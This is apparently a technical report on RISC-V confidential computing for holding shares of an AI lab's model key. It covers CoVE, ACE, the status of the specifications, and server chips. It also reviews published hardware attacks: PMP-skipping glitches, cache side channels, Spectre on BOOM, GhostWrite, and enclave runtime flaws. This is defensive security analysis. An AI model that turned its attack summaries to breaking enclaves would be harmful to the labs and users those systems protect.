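CoVE splits the security monitor's work between two programs. The root domain security manager runs in machine mode, like Keystone's monitor. It divides the computer into supervisor domains, each with its own memory and operating system or hypervisor. The TEE security manager (TSM) runs in one of these domains and protects the confidential virtual machines there.

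The host's operating system and hypervisor run in another domain, but they still decide when each virtual machine runs and how much memory it gets, so they can stop a key-share holder from working. They make requests to the TSM through a set of calls named COVH. The virtual machine has its own set, COVG, which it uses for tasks such as getting attestation evidence.

PMP, the memory protection that Keystone uses, is a poor fit for this arrangement. The host and the TSM both run in supervisor mode, and PMP can't distinguish two programs in the same mode. The root manager would have to rewrite the PMP entries at every switch between them, and there are usually only a few entries.

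CoVE therefore relies on a memory tracking table, which newer drafts call a memory protection table. Each domain has its own table in ordinary memory. The table determines, page by page, whether the domain may read, write or run code there. Only the root manager can normally change it. A register in each processor core contains the current domain's number and the address of its table. Rivos' *RISC-V Confidential Computing* (2025), a set of slides from a company that helped write CoVE, describes how a core switches domains:

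1. The host calls the TSM, and the call transfers control to the root manager.
2. The root manager switches the core's register to the confidential domain's table and starts the TSM.
3. The TSM carries out the request and signals that it has finished.
4. The root manager restores the host's table and returns to the host.

If the host tries to read a page that its own table doesn't allow it to read, the processor blocks the access. With three permission bits for each 4 KiB page, a table for a terabyte of memory takes about 100 MB, and larger pages reduce this.

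The table separates only domains. The TSM separates the virtual machines within a domain by giving each one its own set of page tables. One confidential domain can therefore contain many customers' machines, but a bug in the TSM could expose all of them.

### From creation to attestation

Suppose a lab wants to run its share-release program in a confidential virtual machine. The host first has some of its memory converted to confidential memory, which it can no longer access. Rivos lists the calls that follow:

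1. The host asks the TSM to create an empty virtual machine.
2. It donates confidential pages for the machine's page tables.
3. It reserves a range of addresses for the machine's confidential memory.
4. It adds pages with the initial software, which the TSM measures, and empty pages for working memory.
5. It creates the virtual processors.
6. It finalizes the machine.
7. It asks the TSM to run one of the virtual processors.

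The host does most of the construction, so it could load the wrong software, but the measurement would then be different.

When a share holder asks for evidence, the virtual machine requests it from the TSM. The evidence has three linked parts, covering the platform, the TSM and the virtual machine. CoVE follows the DICE scheme, so the certificates lead back to the chip's maker. The virtual machine can also add measurements of programs it loads after it starts.

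*Implementing Application Processor TEEs using RISC-V Supervisor Domains* (Sahita, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2025) requires the evidence to include the root manager's measurement too, because the root manager can read or change much of what the other programs do. The evidence must also show whether someone outside the chip may debug the domain. A share holder should reject a machine that allows such debugging.

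### Admitting an accelerator

Large models run on accelerators, which by default can't access confidential memory. A virtual machine can copy data to a buffer it shares with the host, and the device fetches the data from there. Rivos describes this method as slow. The host can also read the buffer, so the virtual machine would have to encrypt everything it puts there.

CoVE-IO, a companion specification, lets a device access the virtual machine's memory directly. The device then becomes part of what the lab has to trust, so the virtual machine checks it first. The procedure uses TDISP, a standard for devices on PCIe, the usual connection between a processor and an accelerator. TDISP defines four states:

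| State | Can the device's settings change? | What the device can access | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocked | Yes | Non-confidential memory | Ordinary use by the host |
| Locked | No | Nothing | The virtual machine checks the device |
| Run | No | The virtual machine's confidential memory | Normal work |
| Error | No | Nothing | The device wipes its confidential data |

An accelerator goes through these steps:

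1. The host has the TSM open a secure channel to the accelerator. The TSM also creates the keys that encrypt the PCIe link.
2. The host assigns the accelerator, or a slice of it, to the virtual machine, which locks its settings.
3. The virtual machine gets signed evidence about the accelerator's identity and firmware and has a verifier check it.
4. If the virtual machine accepts the accelerator, the TSM moves it to the run state.

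A lab should release its key shares only after the last step. The share holders could check the accelerator's evidence themselves, or rely on the virtual machine to do so, since they have already checked its code. Relying on the virtual machine makes the holders simpler but less independent of each other.

Devices can also read and write memory while their virtual machine is paused, so the circuits that check device traffic need every domain's table at all times, whereas each core needs only the current domain's table. For each request, these circuits must identify the device's domain and apply that domain's table.

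TDISP isn't specific to RISC-V, so an accelerator that supports it on an Intel or AMD server could in principle work with a RISC-V processor. However, CoVE-IO covers only PCIe, so if a model is spread across several accelerators that exchange data over other links, those links need their own protection.

### What the chip maker has to add

CoVE doesn't require memory encryption. Sahita and colleagues leave that choice to the chip maker, who could use a different key for each domain. A chip could implement CoVE and still leave a key share unencrypted in memory, as Keystone does by default. Sahita and colleagues also warn chip makers to consider replay attacks, which DDRop used. A share holder's policy should therefore list specific chip models whose memory protection the lab has examined.

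The chip also needs a root of trust to check and measure the managers and sign the evidence. Caliptra or an integrated version of OpenTitan could do this, though an integrated OpenTitan would have much of its design in common with a separate OpenTitan chip that holds another key share.

The chip needs an IOMMU (input-output memory management unit) to translate the addresses that devices use and limit which memory they can reach. CoVE-IO gives the confidential domain its own IOMMU, and the tracking table blocks the host from accessing that IOMMU's settings.

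### Which specifications are finished

A RISC-V specification passes through six stages: planning, development, stabilization, freeze, ratification-ready and publication. According to RISC-V International's *RISC-V Specs Under Development*, a specification in stabilization should change only in small steps, and one in freeze is very unlikely to change. The table is based mainly on RISC-V International's *RISC-V Ratified Specifications Library*, whose newest entry dates from June 2026, and RISC-V International's *Ratified ISA Extensions*.

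| Specification | What it provides | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor extension | Hardware support for virtual machines | Ratified in November 2021 |
| Advanced Interrupt Architecture | Delivery of interrupts to virtual machines | Ratified in June 2023 |
| IOMMU | Control over devices' memory access | Ratified; current version from February 2026 |
| Server Platform | The features that server software can rely on | Ratified; version 1.0 from May 2026 |
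| Supervisor domains | Domains, tracking tables, and checks on devices and interrupts | Draft; version 0.49 in July 2026 |
| CoVE | Calls between the host, the TSM and the virtual machine | Draft; version 0.7 in August 2025 |
| CoVE-IO | Assignment of devices to virtual machines | Draft; version 0.2 in August 2025 |
| Security Model | Security requirements, including memory encryption | In freeze review in August 2025; not in the library |

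The library can be out of date. For example, RISC-V International's *RISC-V S-level Physical Memory Protection (SPMP)* (2026) is marked as ratified but doesn't appear in either list. The evidence is better for supervisor domains, because Pathak (2026), a Qualcomm engineer, named draft 0.49 as the latest version on July 21.

The work on supervisor domains is far behind schedule. RISC-V International's *Governing Committee Specification Stabilization Approval* (2023) set a February 2024 deadline for the committee to approve the draft as stable. Sahita and colleagues called it stable in August 2025 and hoped for ratification by the end of that September, but large changes followed. Liu's *Implement Smsdid and Smmpt extension* (2026) lists new register numbers, a new table entry format and new instruction names between drafts 0.3.4 and 0.49. A chip built to the older draft would therefore need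 different firmware.

Ratification will probably take until at least spring 2027. The default schedule in RISC-V International's planning tool allows 81 days for the freeze stage. A specification that entered freeze on December 4, 2026, would begin its public review on February 23. The review lasts at least 30 days, and two more votes follow it.

### Emulators, firmware and Linux

Developers are testing the tracking table mainly in QEMU, a program that imitates a computer in software. Liu's patches of July 23, 2026 add the table to QEMU. An earlier version of the patches supported the older draft, and in May a QEMU maintainer asked for support for the newest draft. The summary of RISC-V changes merged into QEMU on September 4 does not mention the table (QEMU, 2026).

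The corresponding firmware work is also at an early stage. On July 27, Pathak (2026) posted *Add Smsdid and Smmpt supervisor domain protection*, a set of patches for OpenSBI, the usual open firmware for RISC-V. The patches give each domain a memory protection table, and the patched firmware can start Linux in QEMU. Development and testing with more than one domain were still to come, although CoVE needs at least two.

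Patra (2023) posted 48 Linux patches, *RISC-V CoVE support*, and described them as very early work. RISE, an industry project for RISC-V software, lists the work of getting them into Linux as ongoing on its page *KVM CoVE host support* and gives no Linux version that includes them. Device assignment through CoVE-IO is probably further away. Linux would first need to give ordinary virtual machines direct access to devices on RISC-V, and developers were still discussing patches for that in May 2026.

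Rivos has published Salus, an open-source reference version of the TSM. Without suitable chips, a lab can study the design and test a release program in an emulator, but it can't yet rely on the full CoVE design to protect a real key share.

### How ACE manages without the missing hardware

*ACE* (Ozga, Hunt and colleagues, 2025) takes a simpler approach for embedded systems, the computers inside machines such as cars and industrial controllers. These computers usually run a fixed set of programs, so their designers know in advance how much memory the programs need.

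At startup, ACE's monitor divides memory into one confidential and one non-confidential region. It needs only two PMP entries to keep the hypervisor out of the confidential region, and it separates the virtual machines there with page tables. ACE shows that PMP can be enough for confidential virtual machines if the division of memory never changes, although Michaud and colleagues write that PMP is insufficient for them. But because the division is fixed, a full region can't use free memory from the other.

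ACE also creates a confidential machine in a single step. The host prepares an ordinary virtual machine, and the monitor copies it into confidential memory, measures it and checks whether it may run. ACE needs three calls to create, run and destroy a machine. The full CoVE design adds 18 more, which give a malicious host more opportunities to find a mistake. But copying the machine fully occupies one processor core, so single-step creation suits systems that start rarely.

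ACE's local attestation would be useful for a key share. It works without a network connection:

1. The lab puts the share and the expected measurements into a file and encrypts the file so that only the monitor on a particular chip can open it.
2. The host gives the monitor this file together with the virtual machine.
3. The monitor compares the measurements and lets the virtual machine have the share only if they match.

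The encryption uses ML-KEM, which is quantum-resistant. The file can stay on an ordinary disk, so the share survives a restart. But an attacker could keep an old file and the matching virtual machine, then start them again after the lab has fixed a bug. The lab could counter this by refreshing the shares after each update and having the other holders delete their old ones.

### What IBM has proved

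The monitor has about 8,000 lines of Rust, a programming language whose compiler rules out many memory errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer. About 240 lines are "unsafe" code, which the compiler can't fully check. Most of the formal verification so far concerns unsafe code.

A central part of the monitor tracks which virtual machine owns each page of confidential memory. The monitor creates one token per page, and Rust's rules prevent it from using the same token twice, so two machines can't get the same page. Some of the functions behind the tokens use unsafe code. Ozga and colleagues precisely describe what each function should do, and a tool called RefinedRust turns the code and descriptions into statements for the proof checker Rocq. The checker runs again whenever the code changes, and the project rejects changes that break a proof.

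By May 2025, the team had proved the memory safety of a core part of the monitor, including page tokens, but had not yet proved that the whole monitor works correctly or that one virtual machine can't read another's secrets. A memory-safe program can still have logic errors. For example, a malicious hypervisor could supply a page table that points to another virtual machine's confidential memory, and a monitor that didn't check the addresses would copy that memory into the attacker's virtual machine. ACE checks every address to prevent this, and Rust's types help ensure that no code skips the check.

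The proofs also assume that the hardware is correct and that the monitor clears all traces of earlier work when it switches between virtual machines. OpenSBI runs in the same privileged mode as the monitor, so a bug there could bypass the verified code. Ozga and colleagues hope to replace OpenSBI later or reduce its privileges.

### Tests on a real board

Ozga and colleagues ran ACE on a SiFive P550 board with four 1.4 GHz cores and 16 GB of memory. They describe it as the first RISC-V hardware on the market that supports virtualization. The board lacks several features that CoVE relies on, so the ACE monitor emulates some of them in software, including a timer for virtual machines.

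Two other gaps make this board unsuitable for a real key share. It has no root of trust, so the team put a fixed attestation key in the software. Anyone who knows that key can open the lab's encrypted file. The board also lacks IOPMP, the equivalent of PMP for devices, so a network card could presumably copy the share, as it could with Keystone. ACE's threat model excludes physical attacks, and ACE doesn't encrypt memory.

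The protection had little effect on computing speed. On a processor benchmark with four processes, a confidential virtual machine scored 3% lower than an ordinary one, within the variation between runs. A web server handled only about half as many requests, because the monitor clears the caches at each switch and network data has to pass through a shared buffer. Starting a confidential machine took up to 30 seconds instead of about 10. Neither slowdown matters much to a holder of a key share. The tests didn't include an accelerator, so they don't show how much the protection would slow a large model.

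## Published attacks on RISC-V enclaves and processor cores

The SiFive P550 processor on which IBM tested ACE uses an open instruction set, but its design is closed. To judge an attack on a RISC-V machine, a lab has to keep three things apart:

- RISC-V is an open instruction set, a public document that defines a processor's commands and protection modes. Any company may build a processor that follows it.
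- An open core is a processor design whose RTL is public, such as Rocket and BOOM from Berkeley, or CVA6.
- A closed core follows the same document, but its RTL is secret. Thomas, García Arribas and colleagues (2025), in *RISCover*, put most high-end RISC-V cores in this group, including SiFive's U74 and P550, T-Head's C908 and C920, and SpacemiT's X60.

A mistake in the instruction set could affect every RISC-V processor, while one in a core affects only the chips that contain that core. Outsiders can look for mistakes in a core's source code only if the core is open and the published source matches the chip.

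### Flaws at the enclave's boundary

An enclave has to exchange data with an untrusted operating system, so its runtime should check incoming data. In *A Tale of Two Worlds*, Van Bulck, Oswald and colleagues (2019) reviewed the source code of eight runtimes: six for Intel's SGX, one for Keystone, and one for Sancus, a small research processor. They found 35 flaws in ten classes. Most require an attacker who controls the operating system, and enclaves are supposed to withstand such an attacker.

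Keystone had flaws in three of the ten classes. The most serious flaw involved the system call for writing data. A program passes a buffer to the operating system, which returns the number of bytes it has written. Many programs then move forward by that number and write the rest. Keystone did not check the number, so a malicious operating system could return one that was too large. The program would then move past the end of its buffer and write out whatever came next in memory. In a release program, that could be the key share. Van Bulck and colleagues built a working exploit for this flaw.

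The second flaw was a leak through padding, the unused bytes that a compiler puts between the fields of a record. Padding can still hold old data when the enclave copies the record to shared memory. The third flaw was in the monitor's check that a new enclave doesn't overlap an existing one. A very large size could make the sum of address and size wrap around to a small number. Other size limits kept an attacker from using this directly.

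All three have simple software fixes. The runtime can reject a reply larger than the request, the program can clear a record before filling it, and the monitor can test for overflow. Van Bulck and colleagues worked with the maintainers on fixes, but a lab should still check that its copy of Keystone has them.

Keystone's design ruled out some of the other vulnerability classes. An SGX enclave shares its address space with the program that hosts it, so an attacker can pass it a pointer to its own secret memory, and a runtime that doesn't check the pointer will read or overwrite that memory. A Keystone enclave has separate memory and exchanges data through one explicit buffer. Intel's processors also let a caller set status flags that change how an enclave's instructions behave, a problem the simpler RISC-V design avoids. A flaw in Intel's development kit let the researchers recover a complete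 AES key from a test enclave after an average of 881 encryptions. But Keystone was also an unfinished prototype at the time and lacked essential functions, so it had less code to find flaws in.

Later work found more flaws of this kind. In *Ramming Enclave Gates*, Van Bulck and Alder count over 40 flaws in 11 classes, with seven CVE entries for SGX development kits.

Repairing an enclave can also cut it off from its stored data, because the storage key usually depends on the exact program. Wilde, Briongos and colleagues (2026) write in *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* that RISC-V enclave systems have had no secure way to transfer the data. Their toolkit, Keyfort, adds one, along with trusted time and rollback protection, in about 750 lines of monitor code. A key-share holder can work without the transfer, because the lab can send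 a fresh share to the repaired program and refresh the other holders' shares.

### Glitches that leave memory open

Keystone's monitor rewrites the PMP registers each time a core enters or leaves an enclave. Nashimoto, Suzuki and colleagues (2022), in *Bypassing Isolated Execution on RISC-V*, showed that a well-timed electrical disturbance can make the processor skip one of these writes. When an enclave stops, for example, the monitor should change the entry for the enclave's memory from "allow" to "deny". If the processor skips that write, the old permission remains and the attacker's program can read that memory. The team first broke its own test system this way, then Keystone.

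The attacker needs physical possession of the device, a similar device to practise on, a program running on the target, and knowledge of which addresses the monitor protects. A remote hacker can't carry out this attack, but a data-center employee or a thief might. If the enclave reopens its share automatically after a restart, a thief can take the board away and keep trying. A lab could prevent this by having the enclave wait for a message from the lab before opening the share.

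The weakness is not particular to Keystone, because only three kinds of instruction can change a PMP register and every enclave system based on PMP has to use at least one of them. *Fault Injection Attacks on Trusted Execution for RISC-V Cores*, a University of Twente thesis, reports attacks that disturb the clock signal instead and concludes that RISC-V enclaves generally have this weakness. RISC-V International's *CVA6 RISC-V PMP Vulnerabilities against FIA* (2025) describes a study of the same problem on CVA6, an open core.

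Nashimoto and colleagues also propose a fix that needs no new hardware. Before starting a program, the monitor verifies that it has gone through the right steps and that the PMP registers contain the right values. They prove that no skipped instruction of the kind they studied can get past these checks. The proof doesn't necessarily cover other faults, such as a laser pulse that changes a register after the check. OpenTitan's Earl Grey has a duplicate processor, so it can detect skipped instructions in hardware.

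The PMP circuits can also contain ordinary design errors. Boot code can lock a PMP entry until the next restart, which protects a memory range even from other machine-mode software. *Processor Hardware Security Vulnerabilities and their Detection by Unique Program Execution Checking* (2018) used mathematical analysis of the open Rocket core to show that privileged software could still move the start of a locked range. Keystone's monitor already runs in machine mode, so the bug matters mainly if boot code relies on the lock to restrict firmware that runs later.

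*Verifying RISC-V Physical Memory Protection* (2022) later verified the part of Rocket that compares each memory access with the PMP entries, as a first step towards verifying everything Keystone depends on. This comparison is separate from the lock, which controls who may change the entries.

Keystone's monitor, like ACE's, shares machine mode with other firmware, so a bug in that firmware can expose the monitor. *Dorami* (2024) uses PMP to split machine mode into two compartments, one for the monitor and one for the firmware. If the firmware tries to read the monitor's memory or change the PMP settings, the processor stops it with an error.

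### Side channels on two commercial chips

*A Security RISC* (Gerlach, Weber and colleagues, 2023) tested two commercial processors, SiFive's U74 and T-Head's C906. Most Linux-capable RISC-V boards then used one of the two. The attacks ran from an unprivileged program. Cache attacks already known from Intel and Arm processors worked on both chips, and the paper introduced three new attack techniques.

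One of the new techniques, CycleDrift, uses two counters that RISC-V makes available to every program, one for the core's clock cycles and one for the instructions it has completed. Both include work done for the operating system and other programs, so a program can infer what else the core has been doing when the counters rise by more than its own work explains. The researchers used this to detect activity inside the Linux kernel.

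The C906 has a non-standard instruction that lets any program remove data from the cache. An attacker can remove a piece of shared data, wait, and then measure how quickly it loads. A fast load means that the victim has used the data in the meantime. This weakness comes from T-Head's extension rather than the RISC-V standard.

Gerlach and colleagues extracted AES and RSA keys with nearly 100% accuracy. They attacked old versions of two cryptographic libraries, OpenSSL 1.0.1e and MbedTLS 1.3.10, which researchers commonly use to demonstrate such attacks. Newer cryptographic code usually avoids memory accesses and branches that depend on the key, and a release program should use only code that does. Gerlach and colleagues did not attack an enclave, but an enclave's operating system would be at least as dangerous as their unprivileged attacker because it also controls when the enclave runs.

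Researchers had proposed hardware defenses for all of these attacks, but Gerlach and colleagues found none in either chip. Some attacks were more reliable on these chips than on Intel or Arm processors, partly because the RISC-V caches are simpler and more predictable. T-Head responded that it was looking for ways to restrict the interfaces, and SiFive was still analyzing the results when the paper came out.

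With an open core, researchers can test a hardware repair. *Microarchitectural Timing Channels and their Prevention on an Open-Source 64-bit RISC-V Core* demonstrates five timing channels on Ariane, the core now known as CVA6. Clearing the processor's internal state in software was slow and did not fully work. Adding one instruction that flushes this state closed all five channels and required negligible extra hardware. The owner of a finished chip can't add such an instruction, so a lab benefits only if it chooses a chip that already has one.

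### Speculative execution on BOOM

Fast processors predict which instructions will come next and start executing them early. If a prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the discarded work can leave traces in the cache. Spectre attacks manipulate the predictions so that these traces reveal a secret.

Gerlach and colleagues considered the U74 and C906 too simple for classic attacks of this kind. They cite earlier work by Gonzalez and colleagues, who reproduced Spectre attacks in a simulator on a more complex core, BOOM (Berkeley Out-of-Order Machine). Because BOOM's design is open, this didn't require a manufactured chip, but the simulation doesn't show how well the attacks would work on a product.

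The simulated attacks nevertheless undermine one argument for RISC-V enclaves. Lee and colleagues noted that the simple processor on Keystone's test board was largely immune to Spectre, but that immunity comes from the core's simplicity, not from RISC-V. The published source of T-Head's C910 includes out-of-order and speculative execution, and a processor fast enough for a server will almost certainly need both.

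Ordinary test tools often miss these leaks because they compare a processor's final registers and memory with a correct model, and a processor that leaks through timing can still produce the right answer (*Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing*, 2025). Mathematical proofs can rule out such leaks but become impractical for large industrial cores. Two tools therefore look for leaks directly, before the chip goes into production. *SpecDoctor* (2022) searches a core's RTL for leaks from cancelled instructions, and *SIGFuzz* (Rajapaksha, Delshadtehrani and colleagues, 2023) searches for timing differences more generally.

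### GhostWrite

The most damaging processor flaw in this group is GhostWrite, which affects T-Head's C910 and C920 cores. It lets any program write anywhere in the computer's memory. Tenable's *CVE-2024-44067* (2024) gives it a severity of 8.4 out of 10.

Normally the processor uses page tables to translate a program's addresses and check its access. On the two affected cores, a few faulty instructions in the vector unit, which processes several numbers at once, skip the page tables. They treat the program's address as a physical one and write a byte straight to memory.

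An attacker can also use these writes to read memory, by changing a page table so that one of a program's own pages points to memory it isn't allowed to access. Thomas and colleagues succeeded in all 20 attempts on three boards, taking 32 to 94 seconds each time. The attack also worked from inside a Docker container, a common way to isolate programs on a server.

The researchers also changed the code of OpenSBI, the firmware that runs in machine mode. They did not test an enclave, but Keystone's monitor runs in the same mode and is stored in the same kind of memory. An attacker could presumably rewrite the monitor and read every enclave, so a lab shouldn't keep a key share on either core.

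Intel and AMD can correct some processor errors by updating microcode, a layer of instructions inside the chip, but the RISC-V processors in this study have no equivalent. The only known fix for GhostWrite is to switch off the vector unit, which Linux has done on affected chips since version 6.14. On the C910, this slows copying memory by up to 33% and filling memory by up to 8%. The effect on a complete system is unknown. Tom's Hardware's *GhostWrite vulnerability exploits architectural bug in RISC-V CPU to gain root access* reported a slowdown of up to 77%, but in the later paper that figure is for copying memory on another core, the C908, which has a different vector bug.

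A release program copies so little data that the slowdown wouldn't matter. A bigger problem is that Linux applies the repair. An attacker who controls Linux could leave the vector unit on, and an enclave is supposed to stay secure even then. The monitor would need a way to keep the unit off, and Thomas and colleagues don't describe one.

Michely (2024), in *GhostWrite vulnerability breaks integrity of T-Head RISC-V CPU*, an announcement by the researchers' institute, CISPA, reports that the researchers told T-Head about the flaw in February 2024. T-Head had released no fix when they went public that August. The cloud company Scaleway had just started renting out machines with the C910 at the time, and it later sent customers instructions for installing the Linux repair themselves.

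T-Head has published source code for the C910, but without the vector unit, because the vector standard wasn't final at the time. The C920's source isn't public. Nobody could have found GhostWrite by reading or simulating the published code, because it doesn't include the faulty circuit. Some press reports, including Hackster's *GhostWrite, a Serious Flaw in the T-Head XuanTie C910 and C920 Cores*, are therefore misleading when they call the affected designs open source.

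The C906, by contrast, has a bug in both its published source and the chip that lets any program freeze the processor. Thomas and colleagues could reproduce the bug in a simulation, but they discovered it by testing finished chips. There is no fix because the owner can't switch off the instructions that cause it.

### How many bugs the test campaigns found

Thomas and colleagues found GhostWrite by fuzzing, or running large numbers of random tests. Their fuzzer, RISCover, runs the same short series of instructions on several processors. The RISC-V standard defines what most instructions should do, so a chip whose result differs from the others' is probably faulty. The method works on closed cores because it needs no source code.

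*Cascade* (Solt, Ceesay-Seitz and Razavi, 2024) instead fuzzes the RTL of open cores in simulation. Thomas and colleagues used Cascade for comparison and also ran it on the published source of the C906 and C910.

| Campaign | What it tested | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| RISCover | Eight commercial processors from T-Head, SiFive and SpacemiT | 4 new vulnerabilities, and many bugs with little or unclear effect on security |
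| Cascade | Open cores, in simulation | 23 that an ordinary program can trigger, plus others that need privileged access |
| Cascade, run by Thomas and colleagues | Published source of the C906 and C910, for 14 days | 3 identifiable errors in status registers, with no effect on security |

The four vulnerabilities are GhostWrite and three bugs that freeze a processor, one each in the C906, the C908 and the X60. A freeze doesn't reveal a key share, and an operator who controls the machine can stop the enclave anyway. The SiFive processors had no new vulnerability of this kind, but the P550 accepted almost 42 million undocumented instruction codes, which seem to be harmless duplicates of normal instructions. A firmware error made a board with SiFive's U54 sometimes store −1 in memory where a program had written 0. An update has since corrected the error.

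The totals don't show whether open or closed cores are safer, because the two tools look for different things and run at different speeds, and a bug in an open core may never reach a product. Cascade could simulate only 26 instructions a second on the C910's source, while RISCover tested between about 18,000 and 59,000 a second on real chips. Thomas and colleagues found that RISCover's test generator could trigger 22 of the 23 bugs from Cascade. The other involved speculative execution, which RISCover doesn't test.

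### Which attacks would also break Intel or AMD

A lab that adds a RISC-V enclave beside an Intel or AMD one wants to know whether a single attack could get both shares.

| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Effect on Intel or AMD enclaves |
|---|---|---|
| False replies from the operating system | Control of the operating system | The same class of flaw occurred in several SGX runtimes |
| Glitch that skips a PMP write | Physical possession | Intel and AMD don't use PMP, but other induced faults have broken SGX |
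| Cache attacks | A program on the same machine | The same methods work if the enclave's code leaks through its memory accesses |
| Speculative execution | A program on the same machine | The same principle applies, but the details depend on the processor |
| GhostWrite | A program on the same machine | None, because the faulty circuit is specific to T-Head's cores |

Errors in particular circuits are the most independent across vendors. GhostWrite, which affects T-Head cores, doesn't work on Intel machines. Thomas and colleagues name ÆPIC Leak on Intel and CacheWarp on AMD as recent examples of comparable errors, and neither would work on a T-Head core.

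Physical attacks are less independent, because someone with the skills and equipment to glitch one board can probably learn to attack another. But the attacker still needs physical access to both machines. Nashimoto and colleagues note that attackers have also broken SGX by using software to change the processor's voltage and cause faults. Those attackers corrupt a calculation and work out the key from the wrong result, whereas the PMP glitch gives direct access to the memory.

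The lab's own software is the most likely common cause of both shares being exposed. To save work, a lab might write one release program and compile it for both Keystone and SGX. If the program uses a length from the operating system without checking it, or uses a cryptographic library that leaks through the cache, the same mistake exposes both shares. An AMD confidential virtual machine avoids false system-call replies because it contains its own operating system, but the program would still have to check data from outside. Separate release programs that use different libraries would reduce this risk, but the lab would have more code to maintain.

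Two RISC-V holders can also share a vulnerability when their chips come from different companies. The TH1520 chip uses the C910 core, and Sophgo's SG2042 uses the C920. A lab that bought one board with each chip would have had GhostWrite on both. Labs should therefore check which company designed the core as well as which company sells the chip.

### Why there are so few attacks

Fewer attacks have been published on RISC-V enclaves than on SGX, partly because of real strengths in the RISC-V designs. Keystone's separate memory removes classes of interface flaws, its monitor is small, and its private page tables block a channel that has leaked secrets from SGX enclaves. Simple RISC-V cores also avoid most Spectre attacks, though faster ones lose that advantage.

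Lack of deployment probably explains more of the shortage of published attacks on RISC-V enclaves. Keystone has no known production use, and developers still test CoVE mainly in emulators. Wilde and colleagues expect the first wide use of RISC-V enclaves in cars and connected devices, but write that RISC-V is not yet common in production vehicles, though they cite an industry estimate of more than 100 million enclaves of all kinds in vehicles by 2023. Criminals and researchers have had little reason to study systems that hold almost no valuable secrets, but they would have a reason if those systems held a share of a frontier model's key.

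The attacks succeeded easily, which also suggests that few people had looked for such flaws. RISCover found GhostWrite within the first second of testing, on a processor that customers could already buy. Every cache attack that Gerlach and colleagues describe worked on both chips they tested, except those that need the C906's special instruction. Nashimoto and colleagues describe theirs as the first fault attack on a RISC-V security mechanism, and it succeeded against Keystone. Researchers rarely publish failed attacks, so these successes make the targets look easier to attack than they are, but they provide no evidence that any of these systems has survived years of serious attempts.

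A lab can do some of the missing testing before it puts a share on a RISC-V board. RISCover's code is public and needs only ordinary access to Linux and at least one other RISC-V processor for comparison. It found four vulnerabilities, each in less than an hour. Tests for side channels and glitches take more expertise, and the lab would have to run them on its own release program as well as on the chip.

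## RISC-V server chips: who makes them and whether they can protect AI workloads

Most RISC-V processors that researchers have attacked or used for enclaves come from small development boards. Running a large model takes a server-class chip, with many cores, a lot of memory and fast connections to accelerators. By late 2026 a lab could buy a few server-class RISC-V machines, but none appears to offer protections comparable to an Intel or AMD server's. Larger companies have bought the designers of two of the most promising chips.

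### What is on sale and what is only announced

SiFive, a US company that licenses processor designs to chip makers, introduced the BigSky server in August 2026. It has 32 of SiFive's P870-D cores and 256 GB of memory. SiFive (2026) calls it the first enterprise-grade RISC-V server for standard racks and reports that customers, including large cloud companies, already run workloads on it. SiFive is making only limited quantities.

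BigSky is a development machine. *SiFive BigSky Ships the First RISC-V Server* (Burke, 2026) describes it as a way for companies to prepare their software years before their own chips with SiFive cores exist. SiFive has published no price, benchmark results or power figures.

The server complies with RVA23, a list of features that lets standard software run on any RISC-V processor that has them. Ubuntu and Red Hat's Linux run on it without special versions. Canonical, which makes Ubuntu, rebuilt about 30,000 software packages for RVA23, but according to Burke it could include only about 3,000 in its tests because the tests run in emulators and time out. The limited testing matters more for running models than for holding key shares, which requires few packages.

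SOPHGO, a Chinese company, was selling a 64-core server chip, the SG2042, well before BigSky appeared. The SG2042's T-Head C920 cores have the GhostWrite flaw, which rules the chip out for holding a key share. T-Head belongs to Alibaba, which has announced a newer RISC-V processor, the XuanTie C950. A headline in ServerNews' *SiFive представила первый RISC-V-сервер BigSky SF-2U870* (2026) calls the C950 the most powerful in the world.

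SpacemiT, also Chinese, announced the Vital Stone V100 server chip in October 2026. ServerNews' *46 ядер RISC-V и 8 каналов DDR5* (2026) reports that it has 46 cores and that a server can use two of the chips. Six of the cores are XiangShan Kunming Lake, a Chinese design whose source code is public. The other 40 use SpacemiT's own X100 design.

The Canadian company Tenstorrent sells AI accelerators and licenses a fast RISC-V processor core, Ascalon. Tenstorrent (2025) announced in December 2025 that Ascalon was "available immediately", referring to the design, which customers still have to turn into a chip. Tenstorrent's own Ascalon chip, Atlantis, is for development. XPU.pub's *Tenstorrent Licenses Ascalon RISC-V CPU and Tensix Neo NPU IP* reports that it has eight Ascalon cores. Chips and Cheese's *SiFive’s First Server Platform* reports that Tenstorrent has taped it out (sent the finished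 design to the factory). The firmware documentation in QEMU's *Tenstorrent Atlantis Platform* describes the platform as still under development.

Press coverage may overstate how common Ascalon servers are. Wheatley (2026), in *Chip legend Jim Keller's Tenstorrent raises $1.5B*, writes that Ascalon processors power Tenstorrent's AI systems, but Design & Reuse's *Tenstorrent at The Open Frontier*, from the same day, lists Ascalon X as a design that Tenstorrent licenses. A lab that wants an Ascalon server should ask Tenstorrent which processor is in the machine.

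The table summarizes the main candidates. "Unconfirmed" means that a lab would need documentation from the maker before relying on the chip.

| Processor | Designer and country | Foundry | Is the core's RTL public? | Protections that the maker names | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P870-D, in BigSky | SiFive, US | TSMC | No | WorldGuard isolation, IOMMU | On sale in limited quantities |
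| SG2042 | SOPHGO, China; cores from T-Head | Unconfirmed | No | Unconfirmed | Sold; has GhostWrite |
| XuanTie C950 | Alibaba, China | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Announced |
| Vital Stone V100 | SpacemiT, China | Unconfirmed | For 6 of 46 cores | Unconfirmed | Announced |
| Atlantis | Tenstorrent, Canada | TSMC | No, but customers can license the design | "TrustZone-equivalent" isolation, IOMMU | Taped out, in development |
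| Arbel | NextSilicon, Israel | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Announced for 2028 |
| Veyron V2 | Ventana, US | Unconfirmed | No | Unconfirmed | Due in 2025; Qualcomm bought Ventana |
| Rivos's server design | Rivos, US | Unconfirmed | No | Root of trust based on OpenTitan | Meta bought Rivos |

SiFive's and Tenstorrent's announcements don't mention memory encryption, CoVE or a root of trust. A lab shouldn't assume that the other chips on sale or planned have any of these features until the maker documents them.

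### How Qualcomm and Meta absorbed Ventana and Rivos

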